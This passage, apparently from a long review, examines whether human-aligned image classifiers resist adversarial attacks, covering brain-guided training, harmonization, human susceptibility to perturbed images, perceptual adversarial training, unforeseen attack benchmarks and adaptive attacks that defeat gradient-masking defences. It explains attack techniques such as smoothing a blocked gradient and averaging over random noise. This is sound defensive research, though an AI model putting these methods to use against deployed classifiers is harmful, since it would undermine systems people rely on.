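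In the fMRI data, the clouds were smaller and easier to separate in later regions than in early ones. Guided networks inherited these properties, which predicted how much robustness the networks gained. Shao and colleagues then trained networks to match the clouds but not the brain's response to each picture. Later regions still gave more protection than early ones.

This is better evidence than the frequency correlations, because the researchers imposed the property and robustness followed. The abstract describes the match as qualitative, so it supports the order of the regions but not the full size of the gain. The result also makes the brain recordings look less essential, because if compact, well-separated categories provide the protection, an engineer could train for them directly using only labels. Testing a network with equally compact categories and no brain data would show whether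 the brain's own arrangement adds any protection.

The shape of the clouds also describes only ordinary photographs. As with the earlier example of a 99% human-like classifier, tight clusters of unaltered pictures can't guarantee robustness to attack.

The predictors that supply the training signal may have this weakness too. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* examines networks trained on the same Natural Scenes Dataset to predict the responses of high-level visual regions. They were accurate on new pictures, with correlations above 0.46 between predicted and real responses. But under perturbations limited to 3/255, all of them were highly sensitive to attack, often giving very different predictions for nearly identical pictures. Sensitivity to attack also distinguished the predictors much better than accuracy did.

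Shao and colleagues' predictors are networks of the same general type, and nothing in their training would protect them from attacks. A guided network is therefore probably learning from a predictor that an attacker could easily fool. It can still become more robust, because it copies the predictor only on unaltered pictures, where the predictor is fairly accurate. But it does not copy the brain's own stability under small changes. Researchers could test whether this matters by guiding networks with predictors that are equally accurate but differ in their sensitivity to attack. If the more stable predictors produced more robust networks, the present results would underestimate how much brain recordings can improve robustness.

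## Do attacks on human-aligned models also fool people?

The case for human-aligned models assumes that people withstand adversarial attacks. If they don't, a model that closely resembles human vision should share their weaknesses, which might be acceptable. Suppose an attacker could make such a model label a dog "cat" only by changing the picture until people also called it a cat. The picture would then arguably show a cat, and the model's answer would be no worse than theirs. Labelling the panda a "gibbon" was a different kind of error, because people could see that the animal hadn't changed.

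On this view, the target is human performance, which may be below 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated human performance on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. Their best adversarially trained model classified 74% of the pictures correctly under AutoAttack, and they projected that larger models and more data would raise this to about 90% and no further. They then asked people to classify attacked pictures that had fooled the model. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks had produced pictures that no longer fitted their original labels. A model that scored 100% would be making the error that Tramèr and colleagues describe, keeping the original label after the picture's content had changed. The human test was small, and even if the estimate is right,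 people would still correctly classify most of the pictures that the model got wrong.

If a person checks a model's answers, an attack that fools both is worse than one that fools only the model, because the person won't correct the model's mistake.

### Training a model's sensitivity to match people's

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method called the neural harmonizer. Its human data come from ClickMe, a game in which a player marks the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network tries to name the object from them. Averaging over players gives a map of how likely each pixel is to be marked. The maps cover 196,499 ImageNet pictures and tend to highlight animals' faces and the useful parts of tools, such as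 the blade of a shovel.

The equivalent of this map for a network is its sensitivity map, the gradient of its output with respect to each pixel. Fel and colleagues compared the two maps for 84 networks, and expressed their correlation as a percentage of the correlation between different groups of players. The best network reached only 38%, and the most accurate network reached 22%. The average of all the human maps, which mainly highlights the centre of the picture, did better than about half the networks.

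Harmonization adds a penalty for this mismatch to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\, z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\|_2$$

Here $g$ is the network's sensitivity map, $\phi$ is the human map, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to one of $N$ sizes, so the two maps have to match in outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with 0.

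Suppose players mark only a monkey's face, which fills 10% of the picture. After rescaling, the face has a value of 3 and everything else has a value of −0.33, which is then set to 0. A network that is most sensitive to the trees behind the monkey gets a large penalty.

Harmonization raised one vision transformer's match with the human maps from 28.7% to 72.6% and made it about 4% more accurate on ImageNet. A model can rely on the same parts of a picture as people do but use them differently, so Fel and colleagues tested that separately. They revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in each picture and gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether it showed an animal. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although it had not been trained on this task.

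An attacker follows nearly the same gradient that harmonization trains, so attacks on a harmonized network should concentrate on the parts of the picture that people use. But the harmonization penalty does not directly make the network harder to attack. Harmonization rescales the gradient, which removes its overall size, so a network ten times as sensitive to every pixel gets the same penalty.

### The size and location of the smallest attack

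Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, tested both effects in 283 networks. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each from a different category. For each picture, they estimated the smallest change that altered the network's classification by repeatedly running a three-step ℓ2 version of PGD, raising or lowering the budget each time. The average size of these changes is the network's perturbation tolerance.

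They also computed the rank correlation between each successful change and the ClickMe map for the same picture, and called it adversarial alignment. It is positive if the attack mostly alters the pixels that people consider important, and negative if it mostly alters the others.

It took larger changes to fool more accurate networks (the correlation between accuracy and tolerance was 0.70), but those changes matched the human maps less well (the correlation between accuracy and adversarial alignment was −0.53). MixNet-L was 79.0% accurate on ImageNet and had an adversarial alignment of 0.38. The most accurate network, a large vision transformer called EVA, was 89.6% accurate and had an alignment of −0.15, because attacks on it mainly changed the background.

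Harmonized networks did well on both measures. A harmonized ResNet-50 had an average tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, and was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Attacks on harmonized networks also matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. They might distort a monkey's face and leave the rest of the picture alone, whereas attacks on adversarially trained networks altered the surroundings at least as much as the object. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a version of the study by Feng, Linsley and colleagues for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that harmonization and adversarial training both improved tolerance and alignment, but only harmonized networks kept their ImageNet accuracy.

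The improvement in alignment is largely to be expected, because harmonization fits the gradient to ClickMe maps and the test compares a short gradient attack with ClickMe maps. The test pictures were new to the networks, so the match generalises to new photographs, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

The gain in tolerance is more surprising, since the penalty ignores the size of the gradient. However, a three-step attack is weak. In their work on monkey neurons, Guo and colleagues attacked artificial networks using 250 steps from each of 100 random starting points. A short attack can miss smaller changes that would have worked, which makes a network look more tolerant than it is. Harmonization might make this worse. If training has steered the gradient towards the monkey's face, a three-step attack may concentrate its changes there even when a longer search would find a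 smaller change elsewhere.

Without adversarial training, EVA had a tolerance comparable to that of the adversarially trained networks, but this may be partly because it takes pictures 336 pixels wide instead of the usual 224. At that resolution, the same change to every pixel has an ℓ2 size 1.5 times as large. The tolerance figures are also hard to compare with budgets in other studies, because the preprint gives 10 as the top of its search range but reports averages above 10.

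Linsley and colleagues also tried other attacks, and tolerance followed a similar pattern under an ℓ∞ version of PGD. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower and more thorough search for the smallest ℓ2 change, on 100 networks and 100 pictures. Its results correlated with those of PGD at 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment. This supports the broad trends across networks, but with a correlation of 0.71, the two attacks could still rank some networks differently. All three attacks use gradients, and the study did not include AutoAttack or any attack that only queries the network.

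Linsley and colleagues argue that attacks on harmonized networks are likely to affect people in the same way and so become less effective. They didn't show the attacked pictures to anyone, so this is a prediction. An attack can alter the pixels that people rely on without changing what they see. For example, most people would still see a monkey if an attack added faint noise to its face.

### Brief glimpses and slight biases

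Other researchers have tested attacked pictures on people, though not pictures made with harmonized networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed each attack to fool ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They gave each network an initial layer that imitated the blur of peripheral vision. Each colour value could change by up to 32/255, eight times the common limit of 4/255. The 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing, and then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

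People made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. To check that the attack had not merely spoiled the picture, Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down. This kept its strength and texture but broke its relation to the picture, and people made fewer mistakes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, when the picture showed an aeroplane and the attack pushed it towards "dog", they chose dog over cat more often than chance.

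The effect was modest. In an experiment of the same design, reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control. With no time limit, people usually recognised the object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that, given time, the brain may correct the error using feedback connections that the networks lack, or that people may remain just as vulnerable, but to attacks that researchers cannot find using these networks.

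Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, people saw two altered versions of the same picture, say of an omelette. The attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards a different category. People had to choose which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, they chose the version pushed towards "cat" 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time.

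The two-point difference was statistically reliable, with almost 400 participants, but it was only a slight bias in a choice where neither answer was right. The attacks did not much change what people recognised. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures and asked what they were, people made few errors even at a perturbation size of 16/255.

Forced-choice tests can also reward guessing. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that networks give to a wide range of adversarial images, which is different from making the same mistakes themselves. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. It fell almost to chance when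 they controlled for the choice of images and answers, and they attribute much of it to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

Veerabadran and colleagues found some evidence that attacks on a more human-like network affect people more. They compared a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the picture, with a self-attention network, which can combine information from distant parts. The self-attention network had a slightly higher shape bias (46.9% against 41.7%). When people compared attacks from both networks side by side, they judged the self-attention network's picture more like the target category in just over 60% of trials. Its changes tended to follow edges, and people preferred pictures where the changes had stronger edges. But the networks also differed in ways other than shape bias, and when people judged each network's attacks separately,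 the difference in effect was not statistically significant.

### Pictures that robust networks can change

Attacks made with adversarially trained networks affect people much more strongly. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used PGD to alter photographs from nine familiar categories, such as dogs, birds and crabs. It made some of the changes with an ordinary ResNet-50 and others with adversarially trained versions. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among the nine categories.

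Changes made with the ordinary network barely affected people, even at an ℓ2 budget of 30. At the same budget, changes made with a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 led people to miss the original category about 90% of the time. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a specific new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. The effect also held for photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target category 55% of the time.

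The budget is large, however. If a change with an ℓ2 size of 30 spreads evenly over a 224-pixel picture, it moves each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of only 19, and Guo and colleagues consider it trivial to fool people with an ℓ2 budget above 20, because an attacker can paste in another object. Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in a picture from the target category had no effect at these budgets, but blending spreads the change thinly instead of concentrating it as pasting does. Some of their strongest results may therefore come from efficiently redrawing the picture. If a dog picture now contains a recognisable bird, neither people nor the network are clearly mistaken in calling it a bird.

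Even so, the changes have to be meaningful to people, and those made with the ordinary network were not. *L-WISE* (2024) uses similar small changes to make an object's true category easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network sensitive to some of the same changes as people, although Reznik and colleagues found that such networks and people still disagree about many images. Gaziv and colleagues also found that more adversarial training was not always better, since networks trained at a budget of 1 or 10 produced less effective disruptions than the one trained at 3.

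When a model fails at a budget common in robustness tests, such as ℓ∞ 4/255, people would probably still give the right answer most of the time. Attacks on Gaziv and colleagues' best network needed an ℓ2 budget of about 9 before people chose the target category even 10% of the time, and an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most about 6. Veerabadran and colleagues saw few human errors even at 16/255.

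### Attacking a brain through a model

Researchers made all these attacks on people using neural networks, because nobody can calculate gradients for a human brain. As with models, resistance to transferred attacks may overstate how robust people are.

Guo and colleagues came closer to a direct attack by repeatedly refitting their model to recordings from a monkey's IT cortex. Between the second and sixth days of the experiment, refitting made the smallest attacks 2.7 times as effective. A single attempt with a fixed network would have greatly underestimated how sensitive the neurons were.

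The attacks needed very little change to the pictures. At an ℓ2 size of 1, people who compared the original and altered versions could tell whether they differed only 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At a size of about 2.5, an altered picture from a category that a site normally responded to weakly could make it respond as strongly as pictures from the category it responded to most. Even at a size of 10, the altered pictures usually didn't look like they belonged to that category.

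Changes of 1 and 2.5 are well below the budget of about 9 at which Gaziv and colleagues began to steer people's answers. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast between sensitive neurons and apparently robust perception. The brain may correct errors when it combines signals from many neurons, or at a later stage. Alternatively, recognition may not be robust, and researchers may not yet have found the attacks that fool it. The monkey experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers targeted sites one at a time and did not test what the monkey recognised.

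Guo and colleagues propose applying their method to behaviour by showing people attacked pictures, refitting the model to their answers, attacking the refitted model and repeating. Elsayed, Veerabadran, Gaziv and their colleagues did not do this, so their results give only a lower bound on how vulnerable people are. Nobody has measured how well people would withstand an attack designed for human vision.

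For now, the fairest comparison tests both people and a model on attacks transferred from another model. Gaziv and colleagues tested their pictures on a second robust network with the same design and training as the first but different starting weights. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted this network. But the second network was nearly a copy of the one used to produce the attacks, which made it an easier target than a brain, so the real human advantage could be smaller.

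## Does robustness carry over to new families of attack?

Researchers have tested human-aligned models almost entirely against small changes to pixel values. They have tested adversarially trained models against many more kinds of attack, and those results are the baseline a human-aligned model would have to beat.

Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the leading ImageNet model on RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained classifiers, labels 78.80% of unaltered photographs correctly and 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255. On average, the 30 ImageNet models in the ranking score 46.7% under attack and, on unaltered photographs, 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same design. Two of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues compared with people score above 60% under AutoAttack, so weak adversarial training can't explain why those two classifiers'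 categories differ from people's.

The leader's 62% may be slightly too high because the model includes MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in its features. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a model with this operation at 75.28% under AutoAttack but at 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, and adversarial training of much larger models on web-scale image collections has produced scores above 62%.

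### Strong against one attack, weak against the next

These scores cover one norm and one budget. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 on ℓ∞ attacks, using 100 of the ImageNet categories. The model classified 55.7% of test pictures correctly under an ℓ∞ attack, but only 3.7% under an ℓ2 attack that people found about equally hard to notice. Its accuracy was 4.6% under an attack that warps the picture by moving its pixels slightly, and 37.5% under one that shifts its colours.

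Adversarial training with larger perturbations can make a network less robust to unseen attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) scores a network on each attack by its accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training on that attack. When the maximum ℓ∞ perturbation in training was raised from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72 to 89, but the average score against six unseen attacks, including warping, fog and snow, fell from 42 to 38.

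An ordinary network averaged 14 on the same six attacks, so adversarial training does protect against some attacks not used in training. Training on ℓ2 attacks worked better still, averaging up to 51. The protection carries over only in part, and a high score against the training attack is a poor guide to how much carries over.

### Limiting attacks by how different a picture looks

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to avoid depending on any one norm. Ideally, a model would train against every change that people can't notice. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two pictures.

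To calculate it, they run a picture through the network and collect the responses of every layer. At each position in a layer, they rescale the responses to a total length of 1, so only their proportions count. They then divide by the square root of the layer's width times its height, which stops large layers from dominating, and join everything into one long list, $\phi(x)$. The distance between two pictures is

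$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Their method, perceptual adversarial training, puts this distance in place of the norm:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde{x},\,x) \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y)\Big]$$

As in ordinary adversarial training, an attack finds an altered version $\tilde{x}$ of each picture and the model trains on it. Staying within the budget is harder than with a norm, where the attacker can simply clip each colour value. The attack therefore maximises

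$$M(\tilde{x}, y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(\tilde{x}, x) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where $M$ is the highest score of any wrong category minus the score of the correct one. Inside the budget there is no penalty. With a budget of 0.5 and $\lambda = 10$, a picture at a distance of 0.6 incurs a penalty of 1, so going that far pays only if it raises $M$ by more than 1.

A thorough version of this attack searches for the best value of $\lambda$ for each picture. Training uses a faster version that skips this search. This keeps the amount of computation close to that of ordinary adversarial training, but the attack sometimes exceeds the distance limit. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the distance with either the network they were training or AlexNet, an older image classifier, with fixed weights.

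The method uses less human data than its name suggests. The original LPIPS has weights fitted to people's similarity judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left these out and used people only to check the distance. Participants saw an original picture and an attacked one for a second each, with a short blank in between, and said whether the two were the same. Across kinds and sizes of attack, the average AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. Because this correlation is between averages, the distance could still be wrong for many individual pictures.

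### Five attacks held out of training

None of the five test attacks appeared in perceptual training. Besides the ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring attacks, Laidlaw and colleagues used one that alters a picture's JPEG-compressed form. The last column gives the share of pictures that a network classified correctly under every one of the five:

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
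|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

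Perceptual training more than doubled the share of pictures the network still classified correctly under all five attacks. The gain comes mostly from warping and recolouring, where the network trained on ℓ2 attacks is weakest. Averaged over the five attacks, the lead is smaller, about 46% to 40%.

This is the best evidence so far that a limit modelled on human perception can protect against attacks outside training. It works because attacks that people notice equally often can have very different ℓ2 or ℓ∞ sizes but similar LPIPS distances. One moderate LPIPS limit therefore covers them all, whereas an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit would have to be huge. Nearly every picture that was vulnerable to the ℓ2 or warping attack was also vulnerable to the perceptual one. So although the network had not trained on the test attacks themselves, the changes they made were largely within the set it had trained against.

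The same reasoning does not suggest any protection against adversarial stickers. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude such patches from their method's scope because people can see them.

On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues also compared perceptual training with adversarial training on several kinds of attack at once. The best network trained on several attacks, which used whichever attack did the most damage to each picture, kept 21.4% accuracy under all the test attacks. Perceptual training with the network's own distance kept 21.9%, with similar accuracy on unaltered pictures. The AlexNet version kept 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the network trained on several attacks. Perceptual training took about a quarter of the training time and didn't require a list of attacks.

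### Attacking the distance itself

Laidlaw and colleagues' thorough perceptual attack cut the accuracy of their best ImageNet network from 72.6% to 2.4%, even though the network had trained against a faster version of the same attack. They had set the attack's budget so that people noticed its changes about as often as those made by the other attacks, so more visible changes don't explain the drop. The network was moderately robust to many kinds of change, but not to the worst change within its own budget.

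A deeper objection is that the distance comes from a neural network, which can itself be fooled. An attacker could look for a change that people see easily but that barely alters $\phi$, in which case the budget allows images that no longer show the original object. Or the attacker could look for a change that alters $\phi$ a great deal but that people can't see, and the budget then excludes the sort of attack it was meant to include.

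One response is to harden the network that measures the distance. Croce, Schlarmann, Singh and Hein did this in 2025 with CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text. Adversarial fine-tuning made CLIP's distance much harder to attack and brought it closer to people's similarity judgements. Perceptual training with such a distance would be worth testing, because a more reliable distance removes one reason for the approach to fail. It would not make a classifier robust by itself, since the classifier would still have to withstand the worst change within the budget. The distance's reliability would also depend on the attacks used to harden the network.

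### Wood grain, snow and coloured polygons

Five attacks are a small sample of what an attacker might do. In a later revision of the paper by Kang and colleagues, which covers models released as late as 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) assembled 19 attacks that no pixel norm limits, 18 of them new. Each attack has a function $A$ that draws an effect on the picture and a set of adjustable values $\delta$ that control it:

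$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

PGD then adjusts $\delta$ to make the model give a wrong answer. The limit applies to the settings of the effect rather than the pixels. For the snow attack, $\delta$ controls the brightness of each flake. Kang and colleagues had already found that optimised snow could be lighter than random snow and still cause more errors.

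The main score averages accuracy under eight of the attacks. A ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had been adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 and kept 58.0% accuracy under PGD at that budget. Under the eight unseen attacks, it averaged 22.3%:

| Attack | Effect on the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Overlays concentric rings | 47.9% |
| JPEG | Alters the compressed form | 39.0% |
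| Snow | Adds flakes | 30.2% |
| Elastic | Warps the picture | 23.8% |
| Glitch | Shifts colour channels in horizontal bars | 12.9% |
| Gabor | Covers the picture with striped noise | 12.8% |
| Pixel | Makes parts of the picture blocky | 9.7% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 2.5% |

People classified 91.2% of such attacked pictures correctly, compared with 95.4% of the originals. Their task was easier because they chose from a short list and Kaufmann and colleagues took the majority answer of four people, but the attacks still clearly left the objects recognisable.

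These attacks are also a harder test of perceptual training. On the 100-category subset of ImageNet, the perceptually trained network averaged 26.2% accuracy under the eight attacks, while the best network trained on ℓ2 attacks averaged 25.0%. The paper's main text gives the second figure as 22.6%, but the lead is small either way. The ℓ2 network was a strong baseline because it was trained with a budget of about 19, the size of the change that turned Tramèr and colleagues' goldfinch into a pineapple. It was less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 71.6% against the perceptual network's 75.0%. Adding a penalty for variation in the perceptual network's high-level features raised its average under attack to 29.5% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 69.4%.

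A model's average score across attacks can hide how badly it does against the worst one. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. This is possible because an attacker tries to cause a wrong answer on every picture, whereas random guesses are sometimes right.

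The 19 attacks don't include turning an object to an unusual angle or adding a misleading written word, which could matter for models trained on both images and text.

### A model that seemed robust without adversarial training

A large version of DINOv2, with no adversarial training, had the highest average under the eight attacks in Kaufmann and colleagues' main comparison, at 27.7%, ahead of the ConvNeXt's 22.3%. It did especially well against the coloured polygons, scoring 46.2%, and it scored 86.1% on unaltered photographs. This looks encouraging for human-aligned models, some of which start from DINOv2. Perhaps good general features can protect against strange attacks without adversarial training.

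But the eight attacks all use PGD to search for adversarial images, and PGD overestimates DINOv2's robustness. At ℓ∞ 4/255, PGD left DINOv2 with 15.3% accuracy. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the stronger gradient attacks from AutoAttack, its accuracy dropped to 0.0%, even at half that budget. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. A stronger search might therefore also remove DINOv2's lead on the unseen attacks. Tests of human-aligned models on this benchmark should use a stronger search than the standard one, or the results may reflect a weak attack.

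Accuracy under attack depends heavily on how the attack searches for damaging settings. In one comparison, Kaufmann and colleagues tried 1,000 random settings of each effect on every picture and kept the most damaging, which left average accuracy at 74.1%. The gradient-based search lowered it to 7.2%.

Random and optimised versions of the same effects even rank networks differently. Kaufmann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on heavily distorted pictures and one trained on ℓ2 attacks:

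| Training | Random effects | Optimised effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| Distorted pictures | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 43.2% | 13.9% |

The network trained on distorted pictures was also the best of the three on ImageNet-C, and the one trained on ℓ2 attacks was the worst. Both columns show snow, wood grain and polygons, so the difference depends on whether someone has tuned the effect to the model, not on which effects are familiar. Lu and colleagues compared the developmental diet with adversarial training on corruptions and random noise, and the diet did better. The results in the two columns suggest that this order could reverse under optimised versions of the same corruptions.

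Combining the two kinds of training can also help. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial training at 4/255 averaged 37.3% under unseen attacks, and PixMix, which blends other images into the training pictures, averaged 15.0%. Using both raised the average to 45.1%. Training for human likeness might likewise be more useful alongside adversarial training than in place of it.

### More data and unfamiliar pictures

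Training on more pictures may be enough to make models robust to new attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered pictures in six ways, including random colour changes, overlaid geometric masks, corruptions and artistic renditions. They call these alterations black-box attacks, but, as with Lu and colleagues' noise tests, none involves searching for a particular model's weaknesses.

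Zimmerli and colleagues measured the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. This error share was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data, but models with more data also tend to be larger. When the researchers separated the two effects, ten times the data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points and ten times the model size for 12.5. By that estimate, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower the error share by only about 2 points. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest error share, 10.3%, although it had trained on 142 million selected images and some of its rivals on 22 billion.

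They also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on pictures covered with geometric masks. The networks then handled masks of new shapes and angles, but not masks in new colours. Six people who saw masked pictures from ten categories stayed above 93% accuracy even with the most opaque masks, while the best models misclassified about 13% of pictures at that opacity. As with adversarial training, the protection extended only to changes similar to those used in training, and here it failed when the masks changed colour, a difference that people would hardly think relevant.

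An attacker may also target a picture unlike the training data. Li and colleagues tested this in OODRobustBench (2024) by attacking several hundred adversarially trained models on both familiar pictures and pictures from shifted distributions. Robust accuracy fell sharply on the shifted pictures, but the models that were most robust on familiar pictures still tended to be the most robust on unfamiliar ones. Human alignment improves accuracy on some shifted pictures, so it could help here, but higher accuracy without an attack doesn't show that a model would withstand one.

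### Where the human-aligned models are missing

Neither Kaufmann and colleagues nor Zimmerli and colleagues list any model trained for shape, on human similarity judgements or on brain recordings. The main studies of the developmental diet, neural guidance and harmonization ran only norm-limited attacks, and Muttenthaler and colleagues reported no attacks. These studies therefore don't show whether any of these models resists an optimised warp, recolouring or snowfall. Perceptual adversarial training is the closest substitute, but it gets its robustness from attacks during training, which human-aligned models are supposed to do without.

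Some of the 19 attacks would be particularly informative. The Texture attack whitens the inside of objects and leaves their edges in black, so a network that recognises objects by shape should withstand it far better than an ordinary one. The Edge attack alters only the pixels along edges, where such a network would presumably be most vulnerable, and the Elastic attack bends the outlines. If the diet-trained networks withstood Texture but failed under Edge and Elastic, their training would have replaced one weakness with another. An attack on hue and saturation would test whether a network depends less on colour if it starts learning without it.

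## Do the gains survive attackers who know the defence?

Most of the attacks so far were ready-made, and researchers ran them the same way on every model. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive evaluation as one in which the attacker designs the attack after the defenders have settled every detail of the defence. If the defenders then change something, the attacker can revise the attack.

### Repairing the gradient

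Athalye and colleagues' attack on thermometer encoding shows how this works. The defence replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros before the network receives it. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 gives the same row, so the gradient with respect to the picture is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to find an attack. The defence's inventors therefore wrote an attack that operated on the rows instead. Under that attack, a network had 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

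Athalye and colleagues found that the jump from 0 to 1 stopped the gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth ramp, but only when calculating the gradient. The network still received the real code, so any picture that fooled it was a genuine failure. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. The encoding's inventors had also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, which is worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

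Randomness needs a different repair. If a defence adds noise, each gradient is correct for one draw of the noise and misleading for the next. The attacker therefore averages over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Here $f_r$ is the network with noise $r$. Averaging ten draws cuts the random error in the gradient to about a third. With this method, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031 against a defence that randomly switches off neurons. The original tests of that defence used only a single step along a single gradient.

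Several signs suggest that a defence is masking gradients. One is that a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, or that random guessing finds adversarial images that PGD misses. Another is that accuracy stays high as the perturbation budget grows. An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the whole image, so an attack that still fails must be searching badly. It is also suspicious if an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access, since the attacker with access has all the information the other has. Thermometer encoding showed this last sign from the start. Its adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under its inventors' direct attack, but only 67% on images made to fool a different network.

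A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs. Researchers began to treat the signs as a complete checklist, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against relying on it, particularly for networks that use random noise.

### A poor record

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues developed new attacks that broke six of those completely and one partly. They could not lower the reported accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

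Defenders responded by running adaptive attacks on their own work, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen newer defences, almost all of which had already undergone some adaptive testing, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those the inventors had tried and used no new techniques. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated.

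Some failures are more basic, such as a bug in the evaluation code of a defence that a leading security conference accepted in 2024. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) changed one line and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, adversarial training still holds up in tests, but no defence is satisfactory overall.

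This record is a reason for caution about any new claim of robustness, including those about human-aligned models. Two models with features taken directly from biological vision have had closer scrutiny than the rest.

### A simulated visual cortex with noise

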